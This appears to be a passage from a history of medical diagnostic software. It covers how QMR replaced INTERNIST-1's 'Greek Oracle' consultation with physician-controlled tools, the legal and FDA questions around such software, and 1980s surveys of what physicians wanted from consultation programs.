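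INTERNIST-1 was hard to place in this picture. It had to handle the whole range of problems in internal medicine. But in its tests, a person had already done much of the work at the wide end by turning the illness into a list of coded findings. The program then added up points, which is computation. According to Pople, its main strategic weakness was that it could not check whether it was working on the right problem, which physicians do at the wide end.

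Blois's argument supports giving the physician charge of only the early part of a case. By the same reasoning, the program could weigh the evidence and even state the answer once the problem is narrow enough. The boundary between the physician's work and the program's can also move, because Blois based it on what computers had shown they could do by 1980. The Pittsburgh group instead chose a design that keeps the physician in charge throughout.

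### Slow terminals and a rigid vocabulary

The 60 to 90 minutes that Miller gives for a full INTERNIST-1 consultation depended at least partly on the technology of the time.

Myers edited the knowledge base over slow lines to computers in Boston or Palo Alto. The lines ran at 110 baud at first and later at 300, or about 10 and 30 characters a second. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis has more than 70 findings and runs to about 2,500 characters, so printing it would have taken about four minutes at the lower speed and almost a minute and a half at the higher one.

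Few physicians could use INTERNIST-1 directly, so few could have been put off by the length of a consultation. Direct use required an account on SUMEX-AIM, a computing facility at Stanford, and getting one required support from a federal research grant. Ordinary practitioners could not have taken up the program whatever its design, which weakens the editorial's claim that an overambitious model had contributed to the poor uptake of diagnostic programs.

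Uptake was also poor outside Pittsburgh. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. Programs elsewhere used different methods and machines, so INTERNIST-1's slow connections cannot be the only reason for the poor uptake.

Szolovits and Pauker's explanation covers more of these programs. They thought perhaps the greatest obstacle was the lack of patient data in a form that programs could read. Few hospitals and offices had suitable record systems, so physicians had to type in each patient's details, usually in a different format and vocabulary for each program. Szolovits and Pauker wanted programs to give advice at the moment of decision, without making the physician stop work to enter data or read the result. They valued an efficient interface, but thought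 an invisible connection to the patient's record was more important.

On this account, a program could have kept all three features of the oracle model and still saved the physician most of the hour by reading the findings from the record and having its answer ready. Miller's later assessment fits this explanation. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994), he agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though many simpler ones had become common. He thought the prospects for large diagnostic systems were better than ever, citing enthusiasm for electronic medical records.

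QMR offers a rough test of the two explanations. It dropped the oracle model, ran on an ordinary microcomputer and answered in seconds or minutes. It also accepted abbreviations. In Myers's example, it recognized "PAI ABD RUQ" as pain in the right upper part of the abdomen. If the oracle model had been the main obstacle, physicians should have kept using QMR. Its sales eventually faltered, and it is no longer sold. Miller suspects that the company that sold it did not train physicians well enough. Szolovits and Pauker would also have predicted the decline, because physicians still had to enter the findings by hand.

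Some evidence does count against the model. Physicians complained to Pople that they could not follow INTERNIST-1's reasoning, and a faster terminal would not have fixed that. The technology was probably the main reason so few physicians used INTERNIST-1, but the model caused some of the complaints from those who did.

### The value of the knowledge base

When Miller and Myers began QMR, they asked what they could do for physicians with the knowledge base they already had. Myers had good reason to keep it. Looking back on the 1970s, he puts the importance of a complete and accurate knowledge base "first and foremost" among the lessons of INTERNIST-1.

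To write a disease profile for the knowledge base, a contributor, often a senior medical student, started with textbooks and then read between 50 and 250 journal articles on the disease. This usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. The contributor consulted experts about any inconsistencies and took the draft to a seminar led by Myers, who compared it with the profiles of similar diseases. By 2010 the group and its successors had spent about 50 person-years building and maintaining the profiles.

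A store of disease profiles needs much less upkeep than a store of recommended therapies. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3% a year, because an untreated illness keeps producing much the same symptoms, while the best treatment may change within a few years.

Keeping the profiles separate from the reasoning procedures also made the profiles easier to reuse. MYCIN's rules mixed established facts about infections with instructions about what to do next, which caused problems when William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, NEOMYCIN.

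In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse and colleagues tested whether the profiles depended on Myers's personal judgement. They asked clinical experts at seven distant sites to write a profile of perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. Each expert started with the same 109 articles and used software that enforced the project's rules. The resulting profiles were very similar. Because the study covered a single disease and the experts shared the same starting articles, it shows that the method was repeatable under guidance, but not that the ratings were correct.

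These are good reasons to keep the knowledge base, but they give little reason to prefer one program over another, since an oracle could use it too. The unchanged profiles also still mixed causes and effects, which had led INTERNIST-1 to attribute findings to the wrong disease. The new design helped mainly because a physician might notice the mistake.

The premise also depends on the program storing medical facts separately from the ability to use them. A language model learns both in the same training, and its makers cannot remove one and keep the other.

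### Pople's alternative

Pople drew a different lesson from the same evaluation. His 1982 chapter was partly a response to his old teacher Allen Newell, who had told him that researchers in medical artificial intelligence had never clearly said what the task of diagnosis consisted of. Pople set out to describe that task and then build a program that could do it.

CADUCEUS was meant to correct INTERNIST-1's known weaknesses in handling time, anatomy, severity and causes, which would have made it a much better "Greek Oracle" than INTERNIST-1.

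The plans would also have changed the physician's role. According to the summary of the project's federal grant on Grantome, a database of research grants, the group would study "various modes of cooperative human/machine problem solving". It would then evaluate CADUCEUS for diagnostic accuracy, the value of its questions and explanations, and its acceptability to different groups of users. The goal was a program ready for general use by practitioners. The grant also supported QUICK, a 1985 program by Miller and two colleagues that turned the knowledge base into an electronic textbook. Improving the program's reasoning was compatible with giving the physician more control, and for a while the project pursued both.

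Myers gave up on CADUCEUS because of the work needed for the new knowledge base. Miller explains that the medical literature did not contain what Pople's design required. Authors varied greatly in how they reported the findings of a disease. They had essentially no common way to describe how an illness developed or how severe it became, and few published series of patients included such descriptions. A contributor could count how many patients in a series had a fever, but would often have had to guess when the fever usually began, how high it rose and what it depended on.

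Miller also warns that medical experts disagree about the newest theories of disease mechanisms, and that these theories change quickly. He cites the Hepatitis Knowledge Base, a 1970s project that ran into this problem with a single group of diseases. CADUCEUS would have had to describe mechanisms across all of internal medicine.

Myers, who was around seventy, made his estimate of another "person-century" in frustration, but at the group's earlier pace that much work would take more than fifty years. The group had spent 15 person-years on the original knowledge base between 1973–74 and 1982, the equivalent of a little under two people working full time.

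Myers had a sound reason to stop pursuing a better reasoner, since students had to spend weeks coding each disease by hand. His decision left Pople's idea untested, because nobody learned whether physicians would have welcomed a consultant that reasoned well and explained itself. Makers of language models do not need this hand coding, so it is not a reason against building such a consultant now.

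### Friedman's theorem

Miller says QMR's central idea was that the intelligent clinician was the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis. He connects this idea with what Charles Friedman called, in 2009, a "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, the study of information in medicine and biology. Friedman's theorem is that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person without it.

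The principle is still in use. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) say in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* that advances in artificial intelligence have made it more important. But *Note on Friedman’s ‘what informatics is and isn’t’*, a response to a later article in which Friedman repeated the theorem, called it thought-provoking but found problems with the proposal.

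The theorem works better as a test that an information resource should pass. It is not a theorem in the mathematical sense, because nobody can derive it from more basic assumptions and it is false whenever a program misleads its user.

Even as a test, it leaves out a comparison. It asks whether the physician with the program beats the physician alone, and does not ask whether the pair beats the program alone. Suppose a physician and a program each diagnose the same 100 patients, with these invented results:

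| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 50 | 20 |
| Program wrong | 10 | 20 |

The physician alone is right in 60 cases and the program alone in 70. Now suppose that they work together. The physician sees the program's answer and chooses between the two. When both are right, the pair is right. When both are wrong, assume that the pair is wrong too. The result depends on the 30 cases in which only one of them is right. If the physician keeps a share *k* of the 10 diagnoses that only the physician got right, and accepts a share *t* of the 20 that only the program got right, then

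pair's score = 50 + 10*k* + 20*t*.

A physician who keeps eight of the 10 and accepts eight of the 20 scores 66. This satisfies Friedman's condition, because the physician alone scores 60, but the program alone scores 70. With *k* at 0.8, the pair beats the physician once *t* is above 0.1, but beats the program only once *t* is above 0.6. Between those values, the program helps the physician, but its answers alone would be right more often. A physician who always knew whom to believe would score 80, so the pair can do better than either partner alone. How much of that gain it achieves depends on how well the physician can tell good advice from bad.

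The omitted comparison, with the program alone, is close to the choice between the two designs. INTERNIST-1 never worked alone, since a physician had to examine the patient and enter the findings. In practice, "the program alone" means a physician who supplies the data and accepts the program's answer, which is the Greek Oracle model. That physician is also a person working with an information resource, so if the program is more accurate than the physician, the oracle model passes Friedman's test too. The test therefore cannot show that QMR's design is better.

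The omission matters a great deal for any program that outperforms the physicians who use it, but it would hardly have mattered in 1982, because INTERNIST-1 was no more accurate overall than the hospital's clinicians.

### Who is responsible

In 1985, before QMR was finished, Miller published an article with Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of science, and Alan Meisel, a professor of law, on the ethical and legal issues of using computer programs in clinical medicine. In American malpractice cases, courts ordinarily ask whether the physician took as much care as a reasonable physician would have taken, and following a program's advice does not settle that question. American product liability law can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product, but it is harder to say whether a program that advises a professional counts as one.

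A physician who is responsible for the diagnosis needs to be able to check the program's advice. INTERNIST-1 made this difficult because it did not explain its questions or mark which of its conclusions were weak. The physician's responsibility is therefore a good argument against an oracle that gives no reasons, but a weaker one against an oracle that shows its evidence and lets the physician disagree.

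Physicians' legal responsibility does not show which design gives patients more accurate diagnoses. The law holds physicians responsible partly because they have always made the decisions. If programs began to make those decisions, a legislature could place more of the liability on the programs' makers.

Congress has written the idea of checking into the law on medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

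- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

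In guidance from September 2022, the FDA said that software offering a professional a list of options, even a ranked one, could count as making a recommendation, but software giving one specific diagnosis or instruction could not and would be a device.

In January 2026 the FDA revised this guidance and relaxed its treatment of single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. The statute has not changed, and the FDA could withdraw this policy of "enforcement discretion".

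The 2022 distinction between a list and a single answer closely resembles the difference between a program that combines the evidence and one that also states the conclusion. INTERNIST-1 would probably have failed that guidance on both counts, because it gave single diagnoses and offered the physician little means of reviewing them. The 2026 revision allows a program to state a conclusion, but the professional must still be able to review the basis for it. This is harder to arrange with a language model than with a table of ratings, because the model can produce a fluent justification for its diagnosis that may not describe how it reached it.

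The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. If a maker intends a language-model program to diagnose patients directly, the program is not exempt, however clearly it explains its answer.

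## How Quick Medical Reference put the physician in charge

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base and replaced its fixed consultation with a set of tools. INTERNIST-1 put every case through the same cycle of scoring, questions and conclusions. A physician using QMR could look up a single fact, combine a few findings, check a suspected diagnosis or enter a whole case, in any order, and stop after any of these.

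### From printouts to a personal computer

One of Miller's early jobs on the project was to print the knowledge base every month so that Myers could consult it. Miller copied the files from Stanford to Carnegie Mellon, sent them over a slower line to a machine at the University of Pittsburgh, and printed several hundred pages there. The pages were always in the same order, whatever Myers wanted to look up.

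After the IBM personal computer appeared in the early 1980s, Miller found an easier way to copy the files to his own machine and wrote programs that let Myers sort the entries on the screen to suit the question. The project's first paper devoted to this idea, *QUICK (QUick Index to Caduceus Knowledge)* (Soffer and Miller, 1985), presented the knowledge base as an electronic textbook of medicine.

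IBM's more powerful PC-AT and a programming system called Turbo Pascal then allowed Miller to add diagnostic procedures like INTERNIST-1's to the display programs. The resulting program, QMR, had started as a reference work and reached users before its diagnostic functions were complete. Stanford University (1986) described its progress in the June 1986 annual report to the National Institutes of Health on SUMEX-AIM, the computing facility that ran INTERNIST-1. According to the report, the Pittsburgh group had distributed the knowledge base through QMR to more than 20 other academic medical institutions, where students and physicians could use it as an "electronic textbook". The group was still building the diagnostic consultation into QMR, and the main task left was the part that would question the user.

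The group planned to keep INTERNIST-1 running at Stanford for comparison while it developed QMR, and it entered new disease profiles there before converting them for the personal computer. Lack of funding may have been another reason to move to the smaller machine. The main federal grants for INTERNIST-1 and CADUCEUS ended in March 1986, and the Stanford report lists the project as unfunded, although Miller had a personal career award.

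### What QMR kept

QMR took over the disease profiles and their ratings unchanged, but the group kept adding to them, so published counts differ by year. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (1986), in *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project*, give 570 diseases for the knowledge base that both programs shared. Miller and Masarie (1989), in *Use of the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Program as a Tool*, give about 600. Gaspar and Ebell (1997), who reviewed the 1995 version for family physicians in *Software Reviews*, give a later count.

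| Date of count | Diseases | Findings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | more than 500 | about 3,550 | the INTERNIST-1 evaluation |
| 1986 | 570 | – | Miller and colleagues |
| 1987 | – | more than 4,100 | Myers |
| 1989 | about 600 | more than 4,250 | Miller and Masarie |
| 1995 | more than 600 | more than 4,500 | Gaspar and Ebell |

Miller's 2010 history says that the findings eventually numbered 5,000.

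Henrion (2013), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, written around 1991, gives 576 diseases out of an estimated 750 in internal medicine. This is lower than the 1989 count, probably because Henrion was using a reworked copy of the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base.

That paper also shows that the profiles could be used without the program they were built for. Henrion and several colleagues turned them into a belief network, a model that calculates the probability of each disease from the findings. They converted the frequency ratings into probabilities, but they had to estimate how common each disease was from hospital discharge records, because the knowledge base didn't include that information. Exact calculation took about 10 minutes for a case with 12 findings on a desktop computer of the time, and it quickly became impractical for cases with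 more findings. QMR's methods were rougher, but they were fast enough for a physician to use while a patient waited.

### The electronic textbook

At the first level, QMR displayed parts of the knowledge base and did no diagnostic reasoning. The physician chose a disease or a finding and a way of sorting the entries. Miller gives four examples of questions, and the structure of the profiles indicates where each answer came from:

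| The physician wants to know | What QMR displays |
|---|---|
| the commonest findings in acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder | the findings in its profile, by frequency |
| which parts of the history and examination best support a suspicion of lupus | those findings in the lupus profile, by evoking strength |
| what predisposes a patient to a heart attack | diseases with a "predisposes to" link to heart attack |
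| which diseases look much like acute gout | diseases with similar profiles |

The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis shows why the choice of sorting matters. A physician who wants to know what to expect in a patient with the disease needs to sort the symptoms and signs by frequency, which puts fever, loss of appetite and recent vomiting near the top because most patients have them. To judge whether a patient has the disease, the physician needs to sort by evoking strength instead. Those three findings then fall to the bottom because each has a rating of 0, and heavy drinking, tenderness under the right ribs and spider angiomata are at the top.

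QMR could also invert the disease profiles to list every disease that could produce a given finding. By Miller and Masarie's 1989 figures, about 600 profiles with an average of 85 findings each make roughly 51,000 entries. Spread over some 4,250 findings, that is an average of 12 diseases per finding. The number varies widely, since a common finding such as fever appears in a great many profiles and a pathognomonic one appears in only one.

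INTERNIST-1 had done the same kind of lookup at the start of every case but went straight on to scoring the diseases. QMR let the physician read the list and finish the diagnosis.

### Combining a few findings

Miller and Masarie compared the second level to a spreadsheet, in which the user combines simple diagnostic ideas and sees what follows. In this level's best-documented tool, the Relationships function, the physician enters a few findings that seem important, and the program looks for the disease, or group of closely related diseases, that fits them best. The 1995 version accepted up to six findings for such a quick list.

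Miller's example has four:

- fever
- a systolic ejection murmur, a sound of turbulent blood flow as the heart contracts, heard at the left edge of the breastbone
- a slightly enlarged spleen
- a hematocrit below 35, meaning that red cells make up less than 35% of the blood's volume and the patient is anemic

QMR quickly returned 135 ranked possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's lining and valves, came first. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukemia and a combination of rheumatoid arthritis, Felty's syndrome (an arthritis complication that enlarges the spleen) and the anemia that often accompanies chronic disease.

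INTERNIST-1 could not have offered the third entry before reaching a diagnosis. QMR's Relationships function could present several related diseases as one explanation from the start, which partly corrected the "tunnel vision" that the 1982 evaluation found.

QMR stopped after displaying the list and left most of the work to the physician. INTERNIST-1 would have gone on by itself to narrow the list, choose which questions to ask and give a diagnosis, but a physician using QMR had to make each of those decisions.

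The physician first had to decide which of the 135 entries to take seriously, and could use knowledge that nobody had typed into the program. Felty's syndrome, for instance, usually develops after years of rheumatoid arthritis. A physician who had just examined a patient with normal joints could therefore dismiss that entry at once, whereas INTERNIST-1 would have had to prompt for that information.

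The physician then had to choose the next test. For suspected endocarditis, that would normally be a blood culture, which can reveal bacteria in the bloodstream. With INTERNIST-1, the physician would first have had to answer questions about findings that were cheaper to obtain, even if they already knew which test was needed. Finally, the physician had to decide when the evidence was good enough to treat the patient and whether a second disease was present. QMR's quick list had no equivalent of INTERNIST-1's 90-point rule and did not set aside the findings that endocarditis explained.

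This division of work depends on the physician being able to use a very long list. The 135 possibilities amount to more than a fifth of the diseases in the knowledge base, so a disease's presence on the list means little, and the physician has to rely on the ranking or on personal judgement. The lists also contained many rare diseases. The reviewer of the 1995 version had never seen the vast majority of the listed diseases in 14 years of family practice. Myers had wanted physicians to be reminded of unusual diseases, and QMR did that, but they still had to work out which reminders were worth acting on.

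### Checking a suspected diagnosis

QMR also let the physician propose a diagnosis for it to assess, which INTERNIST-1 had not allowed. The physician entered the patient's findings and named a diagnosis, and the program returned three ranked lists:

- findings that the patient has and the diagnosis explains
- findings that the diagnosis would lead one to expect but that the patient lacks
- findings nobody has mentioned yet that would be good next steps towards confirming the diagnosis

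The patient in the earlier scoring example has jaundice, spider angiomata, a moderately enlarged liver and a history of alcoholism, but no fever. If the physician proposed alcoholic hepatitis, the first list would contain those four findings and the second would contain fever. Based on the published profile, the third would probably include tenderness under the right ribs, a raised blood level of a particular kind of bilirubin, and signs of inflammation in a liver biopsy.

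INTERNIST-1 had kept almost the same lists for its own calculations. QMR showed them to the physician, who could see which evidence supported the diagnosis and disagree with it.

INTERNIST-1 also kept a fourth list, of findings that the patient had but the disease could not explain. Miller's description of the QMR function does not include this list. The unexplained finding in the scoring example would not appear on any of the three lists, so the physician would have to notice that it was missing. This is a weakness in a tool for checking a diagnosis, because an unexplained finding is often the best sign that the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete.

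The suggested next steps have a similar bias, since Miller describes them as helping to confirm the physician's idea rather than distinguish it from the closest alternative diagnoses. By 1995 QMR offered tests to rule a disease out as well as in, which made it more useful to a physician who had started with the wrong disease. The physician still had to think to ask about an alternative or find one on a list.

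### Complications and practice cases

With another function, the physician could name an established diagnosis and ask what complications to look for. QMR followed the links from that disease to others in the knowledge base and combined their most useful findings into one list. For diabetes, the list included hard exudates (fatty deposits in the retina), a sign of diabetic eye disease; protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage; and findings that suggest coronary artery disease.

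INTERNIST-1 had used these links only for scoring. QMR made them into a checklist that a physician could use at a routine appointment, when there was no diagnosis for a consultant program to make.

If a link was missing, the checklist was incomplete. Gaspar and Ebell looked up infectious mononucleosis and noticed that the program did not mention a ruptured spleen, a rare but dangerous complication. A physician could easily overlook such an omission, because nothing on the screen showed that an entry was missing.

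QMR also contained a case simulator, which Miller had first described in 1984. It generated fairly realistic patients at random for trainees to diagnose. This reversed the roles of an INTERNIST-1 consultation, in which the user supplied the findings and the program looked for the disease. The disease profiles were not quite adequate for simulating patients, so in the late 1980s Miller and a colleague, R. C. Parker, added knowledge of causes to part of the knowledge base. Pople had wanted this kind of knowledge for CADUCEUS.

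### The full case analysis

The third level was a consultation like INTERNIST-1's. The group was still working on it in 1986, but by 1989 Miller and Masarie listed an expert consultant program as one of QMR's three levels. QMR therefore kept the oracle, but only as an option for physicians who wanted a program to work through a whole case.

In the 1995 version, the physician could enter between 6 and 200 findings, each marked as present or absent, and the program proposed diagnoses. INTERNIST-1's users had started a case in a similar way, but entering findings was now easier because a search function rarely failed to find the right term from what the user typed.

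The larger difference was in what the physician could do after the program gave its answer. INTERNIST-1's conclusions were final. In the 1995 version of QMR, the physician could select any disease on the list, whatever its rank, and open a window showing its complications, other findings, related disorders, tests that could help confirm it or rule it out, and questions to ask the patient.

The Pittsburgh group had stopped making the oracle the centre of its program, but it was still studying the consultation and trying to improve the program's reasoning. Miller lists a 1991 study that compared two strategies within QMR for forming "problem areas", the groups of diseases that a program treats as competing explanations.

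### QMR and the three features

QMR divided the three jobs of the Greek Oracle model differently at each level.

| | INTERNIST-1 | QMR: textbook | QMR: intermediate tools | QMR: full case analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | Program | Physician | Physician, with some suggestions | Physician and program |
| Who combines the evidence? | Program | Physician | Mostly the program | Program |
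| Who states the conclusion? | Program | Physician | Physician | Program proposes, physician decides |

The physician's control increased most over the choice of questions. With QMR, the physician could switch from questions about the liver to questions about the kidneys, or ask about a disease that the program had ranked low.

Control over how the evidence was weighed changed much less. Only the textbook left the weighing entirely to the physician. In the endocarditis example, the physician chose the four findings, but the program rated endocarditis a better fit for them than leukemia. It used the knowledge base inherited from INTERNIST-1, so a wrong rating or a missing finding could still push the right disease down the list. The physician was better placed to catch the error, but only if the disease was on the list and the physician read far enough to see it.

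QMR's first two levels did not give the physician a diagnosis to accept. The full case analysis came much closer to doing so, because it ranked the possible diseases and the design did not require the physician to check the top one with the other tools. A physician who entered a whole case and accepted the top disease as the answer would have been using QMR as an oracle.

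## What physicians said in surveys

Miller and Masarie based their case for QMR's design on their own experience with INTERNIST-1, but other researchers had surveyed physicians directly. In the most relevant survey, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe at Stanford asked 146 physicians what they would require of a program that gave medical advice. Above all, the physicians wanted it to explain its advice. INTERNIST-1 fell short of this because it explained very little, but the survey does not show that physicians wanted a reference tool instead of a consultant.

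### Earlier surveys

In 1968 Mayne and colleagues found that physicians had little interest or faith in computing. Startsman and Robinson found physicians much more supportive in 1972. A 1979 follow-up by Melhorn and colleagues got almost the same results, though they warned that physicians might still be reluctant to use computers in clinical work. These surveys asked about computing in general, so a physician who welcomed computerized records could still have rejected a program that made diagnoses.

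People who built such programs therefore had to guess what physicians would accept. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the group behind MYCIN recalls being convinced throughout the 1970s that physicians would reject a program that could not explain itself, though it had no proof of this.

In August 1980 Stanford hosted a workshop on artificial intelligence in medicine, with a two-day tutorial for physicians. The Kaiser Family Foundation paid for an accompanying survey. Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology, brought the statistical training the group lacked.

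### The questionnaire

Teach and Shortliffe sent the questionnaire to everyone who had registered for the tutorial, about a month before it took place. Of the registered physicians, 85 (90%) replied. For comparison, they surveyed a random sample of 149 physicians from Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated doctors in the surrounding community, of whom 61 (41%) replied. Of the 146 physicians who replied, 46% had no experience with computers, while 22% had a great deal, including designing systems.

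The questionnaire had three scales:

- Acceptance: which of eight real or imagined uses of computers the physician would support. They ranged from keeping medical records to replacing physicians in areas that had too few.
- Demands: 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do.
- Expectations: 17 statements about how such programs would affect medical practice.

On the second and third scales, physicians marked each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Teach and Shortliffe converted the answers to ratings from −2 to +2.

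They reversed the scoring for expectations because those statements described effects physicians might fear, such as a higher cost of care. A physician who strongly agreed that programs would raise costs scored −2, and one who strongly disagreed scored +2. A positive average therefore means physicians thought the effect unlikely.

### What physicians demanded

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
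|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
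| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to voice commands | 0.26 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The rating for the statement about explanation is about halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", and the physicians differed less on it than on any other statement.

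Physicians could have cared about accuracy and still produced the −0.45 for diagnosis, because the statement said "never". Someone who wanted a program to be right 95 times in 100 would have disagreed with it. The answers also varied widely, so a fair number of physicians probably wanted a program that made no mistakes. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as accurate as a human expert if it also explained itself and was easy to use. That seems reasonable, but none of the 15 statements tested it.

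QMR met the top two demands on this list, explanation and availability, better than INTERNIST-1 did. INTERNIST-1 arguably did better on cost efficiency, because it left expensive tests until last, and on simulating physicians' thought processes. Neither program learned automatically from experts.

Ease of use came only ninth, although the length of a consultation was one of the Pittsburgh group's main complaints about INTERNIST-1. The 29 non-physicians at the tutorial, who all worked in medical research or medical computing, rated ease of use at 1.19, while the physicians rated it at 0.35. The non-physicians may have overestimated how much physicians minded the effort, or the physicians may not have known how much effort these programs took.

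### What physicians expected

The average expectation was 0.42, so on the whole physicians doubted that consultation programs would do the harm described. They thought only three effects likely, as shown by negative averages: more government control of their practices (−0.26), patients blaming the program for errors in their care (−0.23) and higher costs (−0.14).

The physicians rated wasting their time as the least likely effect of the programs, with an average rating of 1.05. Hardly any of them can have used a program as slow as INTERNIST-1, so the rating shows how they imagined such programs and is weak evidence of what working with one was like.

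Academic physicians' expectations averaged 0.55, compared with 0.22 for physicians in private practice. Physicians with extensive computing experience averaged 0.63, compared with 0.24 for those with little or none. Teach and Shortliffe describe the private practitioners' expectations as slightly negative, but 0.22 is slightly positive on their scale.

The groups largely agreed on what a good program should be able to do, regardless of how they thought programs would affect medicine.

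### Aids, replacements and consultants

On average, the physicians accepted between five and six of the eight proposed uses of computers. Surgeons accepted fewer (4.4) than physicians in medical fields such as internal medicine and pediatrics (6.0). Physicians were more willing to accept a use presented as an aid than one that automated something they traditionally did themselves.

Teach and Shortliffe thought this might explain why physicians quickly adopted the CT scanner but resisted programs that took a patient's history, even though these programs were accurate and reliable. The scanner gave physicians better information and left the care of the patient to them. The comparison is only suggestive, since a CT scanner also does something that no physician can do unaided.

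Physicians' preference for programs that aid them is a reason not to let a program state the diagnosis, which most physicians would regard as their own job. It is less relevant to whether the physician or the program should weigh the evidence.

Teach and Shortliffe wrote that physicians seemed to prefer a system that "functions as much like a human consultant as possible" and would reject one that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. INTERNIST-1 offered only an opinion, whereas a physician can question a human consultant, hear the reasons and decide not to follow the advice.

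An improved INTERNIST-1 that explained its conclusions, as Pople's group intended CADUCEUS to do, would have fitted this description at least as well as QMR did. QMR's textbook functions met a different need, because a physician who looks up the common findings of porphyria is using a reference work rather than asking for a consultation.

The questionnaire could not have settled the choice between the two designs, because every statement about demands concerned consultation programs and none let physicians indicate that they would rather look things up themselves.

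### The tutorial and the limits of the sample

Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again at the end. They reported knowing 25.5 computing concepts on average, up from 15.0. Their average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of the demands stayed the same. Their expectations and acceptance of the eight uses did not change significantly.

Teach and Shortliffe inferred that physicians who understood the technology better would ask more of it. But the participants may have absorbed their teachers' views. The 15 people who taught the tutorial were all researchers developing consultation programs, and at least the MYCIN group already believed that explanation was crucial. The participants who answered twice may also have been the most enthusiastic.

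The sample was local and partly self-selected. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to physicians across the country, because almost everyone in the study had academic connections. They later say there is no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. The footnote is more convincing, because tutorial registrants had more positive expectations than the comparison group, and private practitioners, who made up most of the profession, had less positive expectations than academics. The survey therefore probably exaggerates how favorably American physicians viewed these programs in 1980. The ranking of the demands is more trustworthy, since it hardly varied between groups.

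### Other surveys of the period

Later surveys found a similar mix of approval and worry. *Why doctors don't use computers* reports a survey of 644 practicing physicians, 141 residents and 148 medical students. Respondents recognized that computers could improve patient care but were concerned about control by governments and hospitals, threats to privacy, and legal and ethical problems. Practicing physicians worried more than students and residents did about the effect on their professional role.

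In Britain, *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers* drew 471 replies from 846 senior hospital doctors and, like the Stanford survey, divided their views into demands and expectations. Doctors who did not use computers were more negative than those who did. The survey cannot show whether using computers improved doctors' opinions or whether doctors who already liked computers were more likely to start using them. Stanford's two-day tutorial gives some reason to doubt the first explanation, since it left expectations much as they were. However, its participants were already optimistic, and they were taught about computers rather than using a program at work.

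General approval was also a poor predictor of what physicians would soon do. In a January 1983 survey of family physicians, 3,894 (72%) were interested in computerizing their practices, but only 454 were interested in doing so within a year.

### Did surveys lead to QMR?

Teach and Shortliffe published their survey results in December 1981, about three years before the Pittsburgh group changed its philosophy. The journal, *Computers and Biomedical Research*, later published the group's paper on the electronic textbook QUICK. Miller and Myers could easily have known about the survey.

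Publications by Miller and Masarie's group do not connect surveys of physicians with the abandonment of the "Greek Oracle" model. Neither the 15 references in *INTERNIST-1/CADUCEUS* (1984) nor the 14 in Miller and Masarie's 1990 editorial include a survey of physicians' attitudes, and the summary of the group's 1986 status report does not mention one. Of the 79 references in Miller's 2010 history, only one has a title about physicians' perceptions of diagnostic programs, and it dates from 1999.

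People who worked on these programs knew of the survey. The first reference in Miller and Masarie's 1990 editorial is to a 1984 book edited by William Clancey and Edward Shortliffe. In its last chapter, *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey present the survey's six highest-rated demands as research goals and add that no existing program met them all. *Testing Reality*, a 1989 editorial in the same journal as Miller and Masarie's, cites the Stanford survey and a 1983 survey by Singer and colleagues on physicians' attitudes to computer databases.

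A missing citation proves little, particularly in a two-page editorial. Shortliffe's 1991 account is better evidence, because he had helped run the survey and had good reason to notice if it had influenced QMR. He attributed the redesign to the Pittsburgh group's own belief that the oracle model should be abandoned. The survey probably did not lead the group to that conclusion, though it may have made the conclusion easier for others to accept.

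At Stanford the survey had a clearer effect. The MYCIN group says it kept researching explanation because physicians rated it highly, though the survey strengthened a belief the group already held. The group had also begun to give physicians more control before it surveyed anyone. In July 1979 it started work on ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy. In the finished version, physicians could choose which data to enter, enter them in almost any order, and modify the recommended treatment.

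ONCOCIN's designers learned what physicians wanted partly by showing them mock demonstrations, changing the design in response and showing it to them again. The Pittsburgh group had a similar experience teaching QMR to physicians at meetings of the American College of Physicians. According to Miller, physicians arrived expecting functions that QMR did not have and had never imagined some that it did. An hour's lecture and demonstration did not correct these misconceptions, and physicians had to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

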